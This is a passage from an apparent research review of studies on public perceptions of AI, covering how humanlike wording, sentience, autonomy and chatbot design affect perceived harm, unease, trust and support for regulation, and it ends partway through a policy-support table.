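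Chen and colleagues compare their figures with those Weisman and colleagues collected before chatbots became popular, and conclude that people now attribute more mental capacities to language models than they did to computers or robots a few years ago. This fits the idea that chatbots changed the picture, but the two sets of figures cover different machines as well as different years. A chatbot that can discuss a novel gives people more reason to credit it with understanding than a 2017 robot did, so the increase may simply reflect a more capable machine.

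### Humanlike wording in ordinary articles

Critics worry that articles mislead readers by saying that a model "thinks", "decides" or "learns". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this concern with 815 Americans, recruited between January and May 2026, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

Participants read seven or eight pages of real news articles, press releases and explanatory pieces, which the researchers had shortened and edited into two versions with the same facts. Some texts were about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. In the humanlike version of one passage, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers used a comprehension test to exclude people who had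 not read carefully.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five matters:

- who is responsible when AI does harm
- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers, with doctors and teachers as examples
- how well testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society.

The researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 10 in favor of an effect means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that a treatment made no difference.

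Hou and colleagues divided the answers into 13 outcomes. When they combined the two kinds of technology, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on the question about teachers. These results do not rule out small effects, which the researchers note could add up over years of reading.

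A fifth group, of 97 people, shows that the questions could detect a change in views. They read excerpts on catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, including a passage comparing its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward they thought AI was worse for society, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). They were also less confident that testing could make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37).

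The second result is less secure than the first. The researchers asked the question about society in the same words before and after reading, but they asked different questions about safety testing, in the same order for everyone, so some of the change could come from the questions. More surprisingly, although readers became more negative about AI in general, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the frightening texts made them more worried about losing control of AI, the danger that many AI safety researchers stress most. With only 97 people in the group, the study could have missed a moderate change in that worry.

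Those 97 readers may also have begun to describe AI in more humanlike terms. Every participant described a picture of a person talking with a chatbot, once before reading and once after. People who had read the frightening texts used more humanlike language the second time, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is weak evidence by the usual standards.

### Why the videos worked and the wording did not

The simplest explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked about the mental abilities of language models, while Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility, jobs, testing and society. A humanlike text could persuade someone that a model thinks a little more than they had supposed without changing their opinion of whether it will replace teachers. If so, both results would be right, and the picture of AI would influence attitudes to its risks less than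 critics of humanlike language fear.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Stone did ask about mental capacities, and the metaphors in that study's news story still made no difference. Unlike both of these texts, the companion video made a claim. Viewers heard that talking to a language model is like talking to a friend who cares, which is new information if they believe it. Readers of an article in which a model "makes decisions" learn nothing more than readers of the other version, and they may hardly notice the verb, since people also say that a thermostat decides when to switch on the heating. The frightening texts fit this explanation too, because they changed readers' views with claims about what AI might do.

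Prior familiarity probably matters too. By 2026, participants had been reading for years that AI "thinks" and "learns", so seven more pages could add little to any effect that reading had. The companion video may have been less familiar to its viewers, many of whom had used ChatGPT only a few times and had never used a companion app.

If claims about AI change people's picture of it more than wording does, advertising is more likely to influence the public than journalists' choice of verbs. Chen and colleagues based their scripts on real online material, and they quote Replika's maker describing it as an AI that cares and is "always on your side". Companies also call their products assistants, so some of the respondents who told Cheng and colleagues that AI is like an assistant may have been repeating the companies' own term.

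## Whether a feeling AI or a self-directed AI seems more dangerous

A humanlike AI could differ from a calculator by feeling things or by deciding for itself what to do. Fiction usually combines the two. The operating system in *Her* falls in love with its user and later leaves him, so a viewer who finds it disturbing can't easily tell whether the love or the independence is the cause. Researchers can separate the two by describing machines that have only one of them and asking people how they react.

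Whether people see feeling or self-direction as more dangerous matters for the AI safety argument that a machine could do great harm without feeling anything. People who mainly fear self-directed machines should find that argument easier to accept than people who mainly fear machines with feelings.

### Unease about a computer that feels

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until a robot looks almost human and people find it unsettling. This drop in liking is known as the uncanny valley. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) suggested that an almost human face is unsettling because it makes people think the robot can feel.

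In one experiment, researchers showed about 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. Half saw its face, and half saw it from behind, with only its wiring visible. People then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 1.77 for those who saw the face and 1.32 for the others. Those who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control.

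A face changes more than the feelings people attribute to a robot, so the next experiment used a machine without one. Forty-five people, with an average age of 19, read about "the Delta-Cray supercomputer". One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, another that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions", and the third that it could act independently, control itself and plan ahead. The computer with feelings scored 3.27 for unease, compared with 1.36 for the one that could plan and 1.22 for the one that was only more powerful.

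Each version had only about 15 readers, but the gap between the computer with feelings and the other two is several times the standard deviation, far too large to be luck. The two special descriptions may not have been equally strange, though. In 2012, computers already carried out long sequences of actions without supervision, but none had ever felt hunger. Gray and Wegner agree that familiarity probably explains part of the result.

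They think the unease also reflects a deeper expectation that feeling is essential to people and missing from machines. If so, a person without feelings should be unsettling too. In their last experiment, 44 people read about a man who was described as normal, as unable to plan, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man without feelings scored 2.88 for unease, compared with 1.98 for the man who could not plan and 1.88 for the normal man. This makes it less likely that the supercomputer was unsettling only because the idea of a computer feeling hunger is new to people.

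According to Jang and colleagues, later research has both supported and challenged this account. In other vignette studies, people found robots eerier when they were described as able to feel than when they were described as able to act, and least eerie when they were presented as tools. Virtual characters that showed empathy seemed eerier to people who believed an AI controlled the characters than to people who believed a human did. However, a meta-analysis found that a robot's appearance often matters more than the feelings people attribute to it. When people could see the robot as well as read about it, describing it as able to feel made almost no difference. The description may matter more for chatbots, which usually have no body to look at.

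Unease is also different from perceived threat. People can find a wax figure creepy without thinking it dangerous. Gray and Wegner asked people how the computer made them feel, not whether it was dangerous. Their result helps explain why people might avoid a machine that seems to feel, and perhaps why making HealthComp sound emotional did so little to make its decisions acceptable. It doesn't show whether people would expect such a machine to hurt anyone. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* used experiments where people played money games with bots, and found that the two dimensions of mind can have quite different effects.

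### Robots that can disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Participants who believed the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening, had more negative attitudes toward them, and were more opposed to robotics research.

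The researchers distinguished realistic threats, which are to people's jobs, resources and safety, from identity threats, which are to the sense that humans are special. Autonomous robots scored higher on both. Both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition to research, though realistic threats often explained more of it.

But the robots that participants saw as threatening were disobedient as well as independent, and the two don't always go together. A driverless taxi chooses its own route but goes where the passenger asks. Participants might have been happy with robots that worked alone and stopped when told to. The experiment therefore shows that people feel threatened by robots that can ignore them, and it is weaker evidence about autonomy in general.

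Yogeeswaran et al. found that people can see robots that look very humanlike as a threat to jobs, safety, resources and human identity, especially if the robots also outperform humans. This finding does not show whether feeling or self-direction makes the robots seem more threatening, because people may attribute both to a very humanlike robot. Robots also have bodies, so they can injure people in ways that an assistant on a laptop cannot.

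To find out how people react to an independent AI, researchers have to say plainly that it is independent, not just hint at it. In some of the texts that Hou and colleagues edited, one version made AI the grammatical agent ("AI is crafting content") and the other made it an instrument ("AI is being used to craft content"). The evidence favored no effect of this wording on worries about losing control of AI.

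### An assistant that turns itself on

Pauketat and colleagues did this with software, and they also tested autonomy and sentience in combination. They ran four vignette experiments with 2,702 Americans recruited through Prolific. They preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction.

They began with three smaller studies, with 374 people in total, to learn what the public means by "autonomy" and "sentience". People associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control. They associated sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness, but when they ranked its capacities, they also included free will and humanlike intelligence. So the ordinary idea of a sentient machine includes some autonomy.

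The main experiments concerned Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does math calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. The autonomous version "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts independently of others. In one example, it turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, gave up its calculations, and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The other version "cannot turn themselves on ever" and stayed off through the same breeze until somebody needed a calculation.

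The sentient Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods. It "felt intense pleasure" at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterward. The non-sentient Corion had no moods or emotions and could not perceive the temperature.

All participants then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss told Corion that it was to blame for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants rated Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience, then answered questions about robots and AIs in general, including the three on perceived harm and the three that make up the AI Caution index. The researchers were therefore testing whether people's picture of one machine affects their opinions of all of them.

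### What raised perceived harm

The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only Corion's autonomy. Participants rated the autonomous version's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other version's at 12. Those who had read about the autonomous version also perceived more harm from AI, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.28), although with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.90 points. Their support for bans was not reliably higher.

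In their second experiment, Pauketat and colleagues varied only sentience, with 256 people. This time both perceived harm (d = 0.32) and caution (d = 0.30) rose. Based on the first two experiments alone, sentience would have seemed the more alarming quality, because only sentience made people more willing to ban anything.

But readers inferred more than the text said. They rated the sentient Corion as much more autonomous than the one without feelings (d = 1.64), and readers in the first experiment thought the autonomous Corion was much more sentient (d = 1.30), so either belief could have produced the extra fear.

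The third experiment addressed this by telling all 741 participants about both qualities, describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy again raised perceived harm, but it did not affect caution. Sentience lowered caution and had no effect on perceived harm. The fourth experiment, with 1,451 people, repeated the design without using the words "autonomous" and "sentient" as labels. Autonomy again raised perceived harm, but only slightly. Sentience had no effect on perceived harm, and neither quality affected caution.

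The table gives the size of every effect that was too large to attribute to chance.

| Experiment | People | Quality varied | Perceived harm | AI Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | rose (d = 0.28) | no reliable change |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | rose (d = 0.32) | rose (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | rose (d ≈ 0.24) | no reliable change |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | no reliable change | fell (d ≈ 0.15) |
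| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | rose (d ≈ 0.11) | no reliable change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | no reliable change | no reliable change |

The d values for the last two experiments are converted from F, a statistic that compares the difference between groups with the spread of answers within them. When two groups are about the same size, d is roughly 2 × √(F / N), where N is a few less than the number of people. For autonomy and harm in the fourth experiment, F was 4.10, so d is about 2 × √(4.10 / 1,447), or 0.11.

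Autonomy therefore raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it. The effect was small, and smallest in the largest experiment, which is common when researchers repeat a study with more people. Averaging the three results, with more weight for the larger samples, gives a d of about 0.16. With an effect of that size, if we picked at random one person who had read about an autonomous Corion and one who had not, the first would perceive more harm about 55 times in 100.

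A larger effect would have been surprising, because many Americans already expected harm from AI, so a page about Corion, an imaginary assistant, could add only so much. Pauketat and colleagues cite a representative 2021 survey in which 51 percent thought that AI may harm them personally, 69 percent that it may harm people in the US, and 65 percent that it may harm future generations.

### Why sentience gave three different results

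Pauketat and colleagues offer several explanations for the inconsistent effects of sentience. One is that news coverage of AI had changed by the third experiment, which they ran after the release of ChatGPT, and fear of sentient machines may rise and fall with the news. This explanation is possible, but hard to test afterward.

The labels in the third experiment presented sentience and autonomy as separate things, which may have confused people who think of autonomy as part of sentience. The researchers therefore removed the labels for the fourth experiment. If the labels had been hiding an effect of sentience on perceived harm, the effect should have reappeared, but it did not. The drop in caution did disappear, but it may have been due to chance. If sentience made no difference, a drop or rise at least that large would occur about 4 percent of the time, and the researchers tested many outcomes,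 which made such a result more likely.

The most convincing explanation is that sentience frightens people partly because they assume a machine with feelings will also act for itself. Participants in the second experiment were free to assume this. In the third and fourth, the text specified whether Corion was autonomous. The effect of sentience on perceived autonomy then shrank from 1.64 to between 0.4 and 0.5, and its effect on perceived harm disappeared. Exploratory analyses in the fourth experiment also suggested that the descriptions raised perceived harm by making Corion seem more autonomous.

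By a rough calculation, the increase in perceived autonomy may explain about half of the effect of describing feelings on perceived harm. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's autonomy rating by 63 points and perceived harm by 0.28. In the second, the description of feelings raised the autonomy rating by 37 points. If harm rises in proportion, those 37 points would add about 0.16, half of the 0.32 increase found. The rest might come from feeling itself, from news at the time or from chance, since an experiment of that size can easily overstate or understate an effect by 0.1 or more.

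Pauketat and colleagues also mention a reason why autonomy might be more threatening than feeling even when people consider each separately. Earlier research found that people feel more threatened by nonhumans that seem to have capacities they consider uniquely human, such as wisdom or autonomy, than by nonhumans with capacities that other animals have too, such as pain. This seems to contradict Gray and Wegner, who hold that people regard feeling as the essence of being human.

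Both findings could be right if people's reactions depend on whether they compare humans with machines or with animals. Feeling distinguishes humans from machines, so a machine that feels seems to be in the wrong category and unsettles people. Humans differ from animals in governing themselves, so a machine that governs itself looks like a competitor. On this account, a sentient machine would be eerier and an autonomous machine more dangerous, as the two sets of experiments found. However, nobody has tested this by asking the same people about unease and harm, and the experiments also differ in their machines, their samples and the decade in which people took part.

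### Why sentience still had the larger average effect

Pauketat and colleagues also combined the data from all four experiments and concluded that sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did, with an average d of 0.90 against 0.70. This doesn't show that sentience is what people fear, because the average covers seven outcomes, three of which are ratings of Corion's own autonomy, sentience and mind.

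Those ratings produced most of the difference. In the fourth experiment, after setting aside the effect of autonomy, sentience accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how much of a mind people thought Corion had, while autonomy accounted for 11 percent. Autonomy accounted for 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived harm, and sentience for less. The questionnaire on mind included items such as "having feelings", so describing Corion as having feelings was bound to raise the score. Pauketat and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the analysis without the ratings of autonomy and sentience, but they still included the ratings of mind.

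The effects on moral concern were smaller and easier to interpret. The researchers asked whether robots and AIs deserve respectful treatment and whether considerations of fairness apply to them. In the first experiment, autonomy raised both measures (d = 0.44 and 0.33). In the second, sentience raised concern for fairness (d = 0.26), but its effect on respectful treatment (d = 0.24) narrowly missed statistical significance. In the fourth, autonomy and sentience each raised both measures, but a Corion with both qualities did not receive reliably more concern than a Corion with one.

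So an autonomous machine seemed both more dangerous and more deserving of respect. The two reactions are compatible, since people can both fear and respect a bear. The story about Corion's unfair boss may have made every group more sympathetic to the assistant and so less likely to see it as a threat. Without a group that read no such story, we can't tell how much this reduced the effects on perceived harm.

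Sympathy also makes the AI Caution index harder to interpret. One person may want to ban sentient AI because it might turn on us, and another because it might suffer. A third may oppose the ban because they feel that a being like Corion has as much right to exist as anyone. A description of a happy, sensitive machine could push these people in different directions and leave the average unchanged. Pauketat and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out the question about sentient AI, so this cannot be the whole explanation for the missing effects on policy.

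### Why more fear did not mean more support for bans

Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful but did not make them more willing to ban anything. This is puzzling because perceived harm and caution usually go together, and their correlation in the four experiments was between 0.45 and 0.58, which is strong for questions of this kind. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that how people picture one AI's capacities may have little effect on their policy preferences.

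The index may have covered the wrong policies, since none of its three bans concerns machines that act without supervision. Someone alarmed by the autonomous Corion might want a law requiring every assistant to have an off switch, but the questionnaire had no question about this. Złotowski and colleagues asked about robotics research, which is closer to what their participants had just seen, and did find more opposition. Their robots could also disregard commands, which may be more alarming than turning on without permission.

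The effect on policy may also have been too small to detect, and the published figures make it possible to estimate how small. In the fourth experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by about 0.107 standard deviations (0.11 when rounded), and harm and caution had a correlation of 0.58. Suppose that the correlation is entirely due to perceived harm making people more cautious. A rise of one standard deviation in harm would then raise caution by 0.58 standard deviations, so the rise that autonomy caused would increase caution by

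0.107 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations.

Researchers conventionally want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Meeting that standard with two equal groups takes a total of about 31.4 / d² people, or roughly 8,000 when d is 0.062. The experiment had 1,451, which gave it only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The assumption is also generous, because some people probably distrust all new technology and would score high on both harm and caution even if neither attitude influenced the other. If only half of the link between harm and caution is causal, the expected change in caution halves and the necessary sample quadruples, to more than 30,000.

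The lack of an effect in the fourth experiment therefore does not show that fear has no influence on policy views. With 1,451 participants, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of autonomy on caution much larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, but it found almost no difference. This shows only that one description of an independent assistant does not change many people's minds about bans. In surveys, people who perceive more risk from AI tend to support more regulation, but a lifetime of news and experience may have shaped both attitudes.

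### The missing unfeeling optimizer

None of the four versions of Corion matches the machine in the AI safety argument. Bostrom's paperclip maker is dangerous because nothing distracts it from its goal, whereas the autonomous Corion abandons its goal as soon as a breeze comes in and spends the rest of the day reading. Readers may have found it unpredictable or even charming, but it didn't show them a machine that pursues one aim at everyone else's expense. The machine in the safety argument is also powerful enough to get its way when people object, while Corion does calculations and summarizes information.

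The Corion that is neither autonomous nor sentient matches the optimizer even less well. Like the calculator, it has no feelings, but it cannot turn itself on, so it poses almost no threat. The closest match is the Corion that is autonomous but not sentient, since it acts by itself and has no moods or emotions.

In the third experiment, people who read about this version perceived more harm from AI than people who read about the version with neither quality, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = 0.067; a gap at least this large would appear about 7 times in 100 if the descriptions made no difference). Only the Corion with both qualities seemed reliably more threatening than the one with neither. It also seemed reliably more threatening than the Corion that was sentient but not autonomous, but not than the one that was autonomous without feelings.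 People thought AI deserved better treatment after reading about the Corion with both qualities than after reading about the one that was only autonomous.

In the fourth experiment, no two versions differed reliably on perceived harm. This is consistent with the overall effect of autonomy, which comes from comparing all 726 people who read about an autonomous Corion with all 725 who did not. A comparison between two versions uses only half as many people and would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.2. No two versions differed reliably on caution in either experiment.

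In both experiments, Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy raised perceived harm by about the same amount whether Corion felt intense pleasure or nothing at all. Autonomy should frighten people much less in an emotionless Corion if they think that only a machine with feelings would bother to harm anyone, and more if they think that a machine without feelings is more ruthless. Such comparisons need even larger samples than simple ones, so the experiments could have missed a moderate difference.

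This result is mildly encouraging for AI safety researchers, because the people in these experiments did not seem to need a machine to have feelings before they could see it as harmful. But if the public had absorbed the picture of a relentless, unfeeling optimizer, one would expect a machine's lack of feeling to alarm people in itself, and the result does not support that.

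## Whether a humanlike AI is trusted more

Whether people will rely on an AI is a separate question from whether they think it endangers society. Researchers measure reliance by asking people how much they trust a system, or how risky it would be to follow its advice. They also observe whether people follow the advice, which is a better measure.

### A car named Iris

Some of the early interest in the question came from carmakers. The psychologist Nicholas Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that a General Motors grant supported his research on self-driving cars because manufacturers wanted to know whether people would hand over control.

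In *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), 100 people drove in a simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own speed and steering, and an experimenter explained its features. The third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that explained the features instead.

On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participants' car in a crash that the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid. They reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer, so they recorded heart rates and had 42 students judge from video how startled each driver looked. People with Iris stayed calmer than people with the nameless self-driving car (d = 0.68). They also put less blame on the car and its makers (d = 0.44), although the other vehicle had plainly caused the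 crash. But when the researchers asked people directly how safe and confident they felt, the difference between the two self-driving cars was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Calm is an imperfect sign of trust, since a pleasant voice may soothe a driver who has no opinion of the car's skill. The measure of human-likeness is a bigger problem. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These are all abilities, and participants weren't asked whether the car could be happy or afraid, so the experiment mostly shows that people trust a car that seems clever.

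The result is now mainly of historical interest. A talking car was a novelty in 2014, and there is reason to doubt that reactions to a novelty last, since Heyselaar repeated the old politeness experiment and did not get the original result.

### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto and colleagues measured separately how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was and how much they thought it could feel. In July and August 2024, they recruited 410 American adults, matched to the population by age and gender. Participants rated ChatGPT's mental capacities and answered 40 general knowledge questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

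The researchers measured trust by how often people switched answers when advice presented as ChatGPT's disagreed with theirs. It disagreed on 39 percent of the questions, and people then switched 58 percent of the time. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right about 62 percent of the time, no better than the participants, so switching did not improve their scores. The high switching rate therefore shows that people relied on ChatGPT, but not that they used good judgment.

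People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its advice more often, by an estimated 3 percentage points or so for every 10 extra points of rated intelligence out of 100. People who credited it with more feelings, such as happiness or fear, switched slightly less often. This second link was weaker and only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), though a Bayesian analysis supported it more firmly. Ratings of consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with switching, and there was strong evidence against a positive link.

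People who thought ChatGPT more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more willing to act on it. Perhaps it feels rude to say you distrust something that might be conscious. The driving simulator study found the reverse, with calmer behavior but no reliable difference in stated trust, so neither measure can be used in place of the other.

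Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may find advice from an emotional machine less persuasive because the machine seems biased or unpredictable. The link may also reflect who credits ChatGPT with feelings. People who often used companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT more conscious and also took less of its advice, and a survey cannot show whether they took less because of how they saw ChatGPT or because of some other difference between them and other users.

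The task also suited an unfeeling calculator, because comparing populations requires no sympathy. Colombatto and colleagues expect that a capacity for emotion could matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. This is consistent with Castelo and colleagues' finding that people use algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seem emotionally humanlike, but nobody has run the advice experiment on relationship or mental health questions.

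### A financial adviser named David

Investment advice is a useful test of trust because users can lose money by following bad advice. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, nearly all of them in the US, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was called either David or a code such as "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly or a procedural style, which made eight versions. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how humanlike the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

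The friendly writing did the most to make the chatbot seem human, the photograph helped a little, and the name alone had no effect. None of the versions changed how much people trusted the chatbot. But people who *perceived* it as more humanlike trusted it more, whichever version they had.

The researchers distinguished trust in the chatbot's competence from trust based on its apparent warmth and goodwill. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.218 points more trust in its competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the effect of human-likeness on risk that runs through trust:

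0.218 × (−0.320) ≈ −0.070.

Among people with the same trust in the chatbot's competence, however, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Adding this direct link to the indirect one through trust gives 0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084, so overall, people who found the adviser more humanlike thought its recommendation slightly riskier, even though they trusted its competence more.

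The balance depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. The table shows how much perceived risk changed for each extra point of human-likeness.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Through trust in competence | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.093 | 0.042 (could be chance) |
| High | −0.060 | 0.161 |

To people who knew little, a humanlike adviser seemed more competent, which roughly offset any extra worry. Knowledgeable people also found it somewhat reassuring, but the direct link between humanlikeness and perceived risk outweighed this. (The paper's abstract says that trust also raised perceived risk in this group, but its detailed results give the negative figure in the table.) Reani and colleagues suggest that experts may take friendliness as a sign of salesmanship or poor reasoning. Overall, trust in the chatbot's warmth did not make the investment seem safer, and may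 have made it seem slightly riskier. By contrast, the metaphor study by Cheng and colleagues found that the warmth of people's metaphors predicted their trust in AI.

These links are small. All the factors together explained about 7 percent of the variation in perceived risk, and the direct link disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The researchers also caution that they cannot tell what caused what, because people answered every question in one sitting.

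The lack of any effect from the eight versions does not settle the matter either. The most humanlike version scored only 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most machinelike one. If each point of human-likeness raises trust in competence by 0.218 points, the rate above, this difference would raise trust by about 0.12 points (d of roughly 0.14). Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 1,500 people across the two groups, which together had about 300.

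### Friendlier without being trusted more

In a larger test, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the US chat in their own languages with a chatbot about everyday subjects, such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest version was neutral and factual.

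People rated the first version as more humanlike, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages (d = 0.25). They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. Then they played a trust game for real rewards, in which they could hand the chatbot up to 100 points in the hope that it would give something back. The two versions received practically the same amount (d = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the researchers could rule out a difference larger than about d = 0.2.

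The researchers think trust stayed the same because perceived competence did. But a trust game tests goodwill more than skill, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have taken the friendlier chatbot's advice on a factual question.

In an earlier part of the project, 1,100 people in ten countries described what had made a chatbot seem human or not. Of these, 32 percent mentioned the flow of conversation, 23 percent mentioned the speed of its replies, and fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. A chatbot can therefore come to seem more humanlike to users without their believing it has an inner life.

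Most earlier research suggests that people trust humanlike AI more. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, by Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and humanlike features, such as appearance, voice and personality. Such an average can hide large differences between places. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, humanlike design raised stated trust in Brazil, but one humanlike version lowered it in Japan. These results are tentative because each country had only about 100 people per version. They also do not fit well with *Bridging the trust gap*, another pooled analysis, which found that human-likeness influenced trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones.

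### What people think a job requires

People want different qualities from different machines, just as they want different qualities from a judge and a nurse. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) based a prediction on this in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. They then rated how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

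Someone might think that a good doctor should score 90 for sincerity and that AI could reach only 40, so AI fails that requirement. If the same person thinks a doctor should score 90 for competence and AI could reach 95, AI meets that one (these figures are invented). The researchers counted how many of the eight requirements AI met and predicted that fear would fall as the count rose. It did, by about one point out of 100 for each requirement met. Someone who thinks AI has everything a doctor needs except sincerity should therefore be only slightly more afraid of an AI doctor than someone who thinks it has everything.

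The count is a very weak predictor of an individual's fear, accounting for 0.4 percent of the variation. When Dong and colleagues compared national averages for each job, it accounted for 40 percent. The figure is higher partly because averaging 500 answers removes much of what makes individuals differ, such as how freely they use the top of a scale. Another reason is that certain jobs worry people everywhere, and the figure fell to 15 percent once the analysis allowed for this.

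How highly people rated AI's qualities, such as warmth, did not by itself predict how much they feared it, either for individuals or for countries. The ratings mattered only in relation to the job AI would do, which supports the view that people's reactions depend on the system and the question. This also suggests that the aversion to machines in medicine and moral decisions comes partly from high expectations of doctors and judges.

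AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in all 20 countries, and people feared them more than the count of unmet requirements predicted. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that AI journalists usually came last because readers can decide what to do with a news story, whereas a court ruling leaves people little choice. If so, part of the fear is of a machine's power over people, whatever its personality. The prediction also failed in China, Japan and Turkey, the three countries with the least fear, though a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance.

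The survey cannot show that unmet requirements cause fear. People who fear "AI being a doctor" may also be worried about doctors' jobs as well as their own treatment.

### When a humanlike machine reassures and when it unsettles

Giving a car the name Iris and a voice calmed its drivers, but Gray and Wegner's readers felt uneasy about a supercomputer that could feel hunger and fear. These results don't conflict, because the two machines were humanlike in different ways. The name and voice made the car seem better at sensing and planning, while the supercomputer was described as having feelings that its work did not require.

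The evidence that humanlike features increase trust is strongest where they make a machine seem more competent at a skilled task. Where they only make it friendlier, as in the conversations about food, people chat with it more but don't entrust more to it. A machine that seems to have feelings can unsettle people, and those who attributed feelings to ChatGPT tended to rely slightly less on its factual advice. Apparent feelings may increase trust when a task seems to require them, but the evidence on that is mixed.

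The user's control over the machine may matter too. Drivers pressed a button to hand over the driving to Iris. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and it made people expect more harm from AI. No study has varied ability, feeling and user control in the same machine while measuring both trust and fear.

People can trust a machine's ability and still fear it. Waytz and colleagues use "trust" to mean only confidence that a machine will do its job well. They predicted that believing a machine could think and plan would make a self-driving car seem safer and a robot built to kill seem "more lethal and sinister", but they tested only the car.

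## Which picture goes with support for which policies

Someone can trust a chatbot with a tax question and still want the government to stop companies from building a more powerful one, so researchers have to ask people directly which rules they want. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans about 13 problems in governing AI. Respondents considered all 13 important for companies and governments to manage, but had only low to moderate trust in either. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which draws on 218 opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, similarly finds that people in the US and the UK broadly support regulation but doubt that companies or governments can carry it out well on their own.

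None of this shows whether a person's picture of AI affects the rules they want. Testing this requires a survey that measures both in the same people, as the 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey did.

### What Americans said they would support

The supplement, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July 2023, focused on safety and regulation. The main AIMS wave, a few weeks earlier, focused on the moral treatment of sentient AI. The table combines figures from both, taken from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), the revised paper on the first AIMS waves, and Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*.

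| Policy | Support in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| Global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
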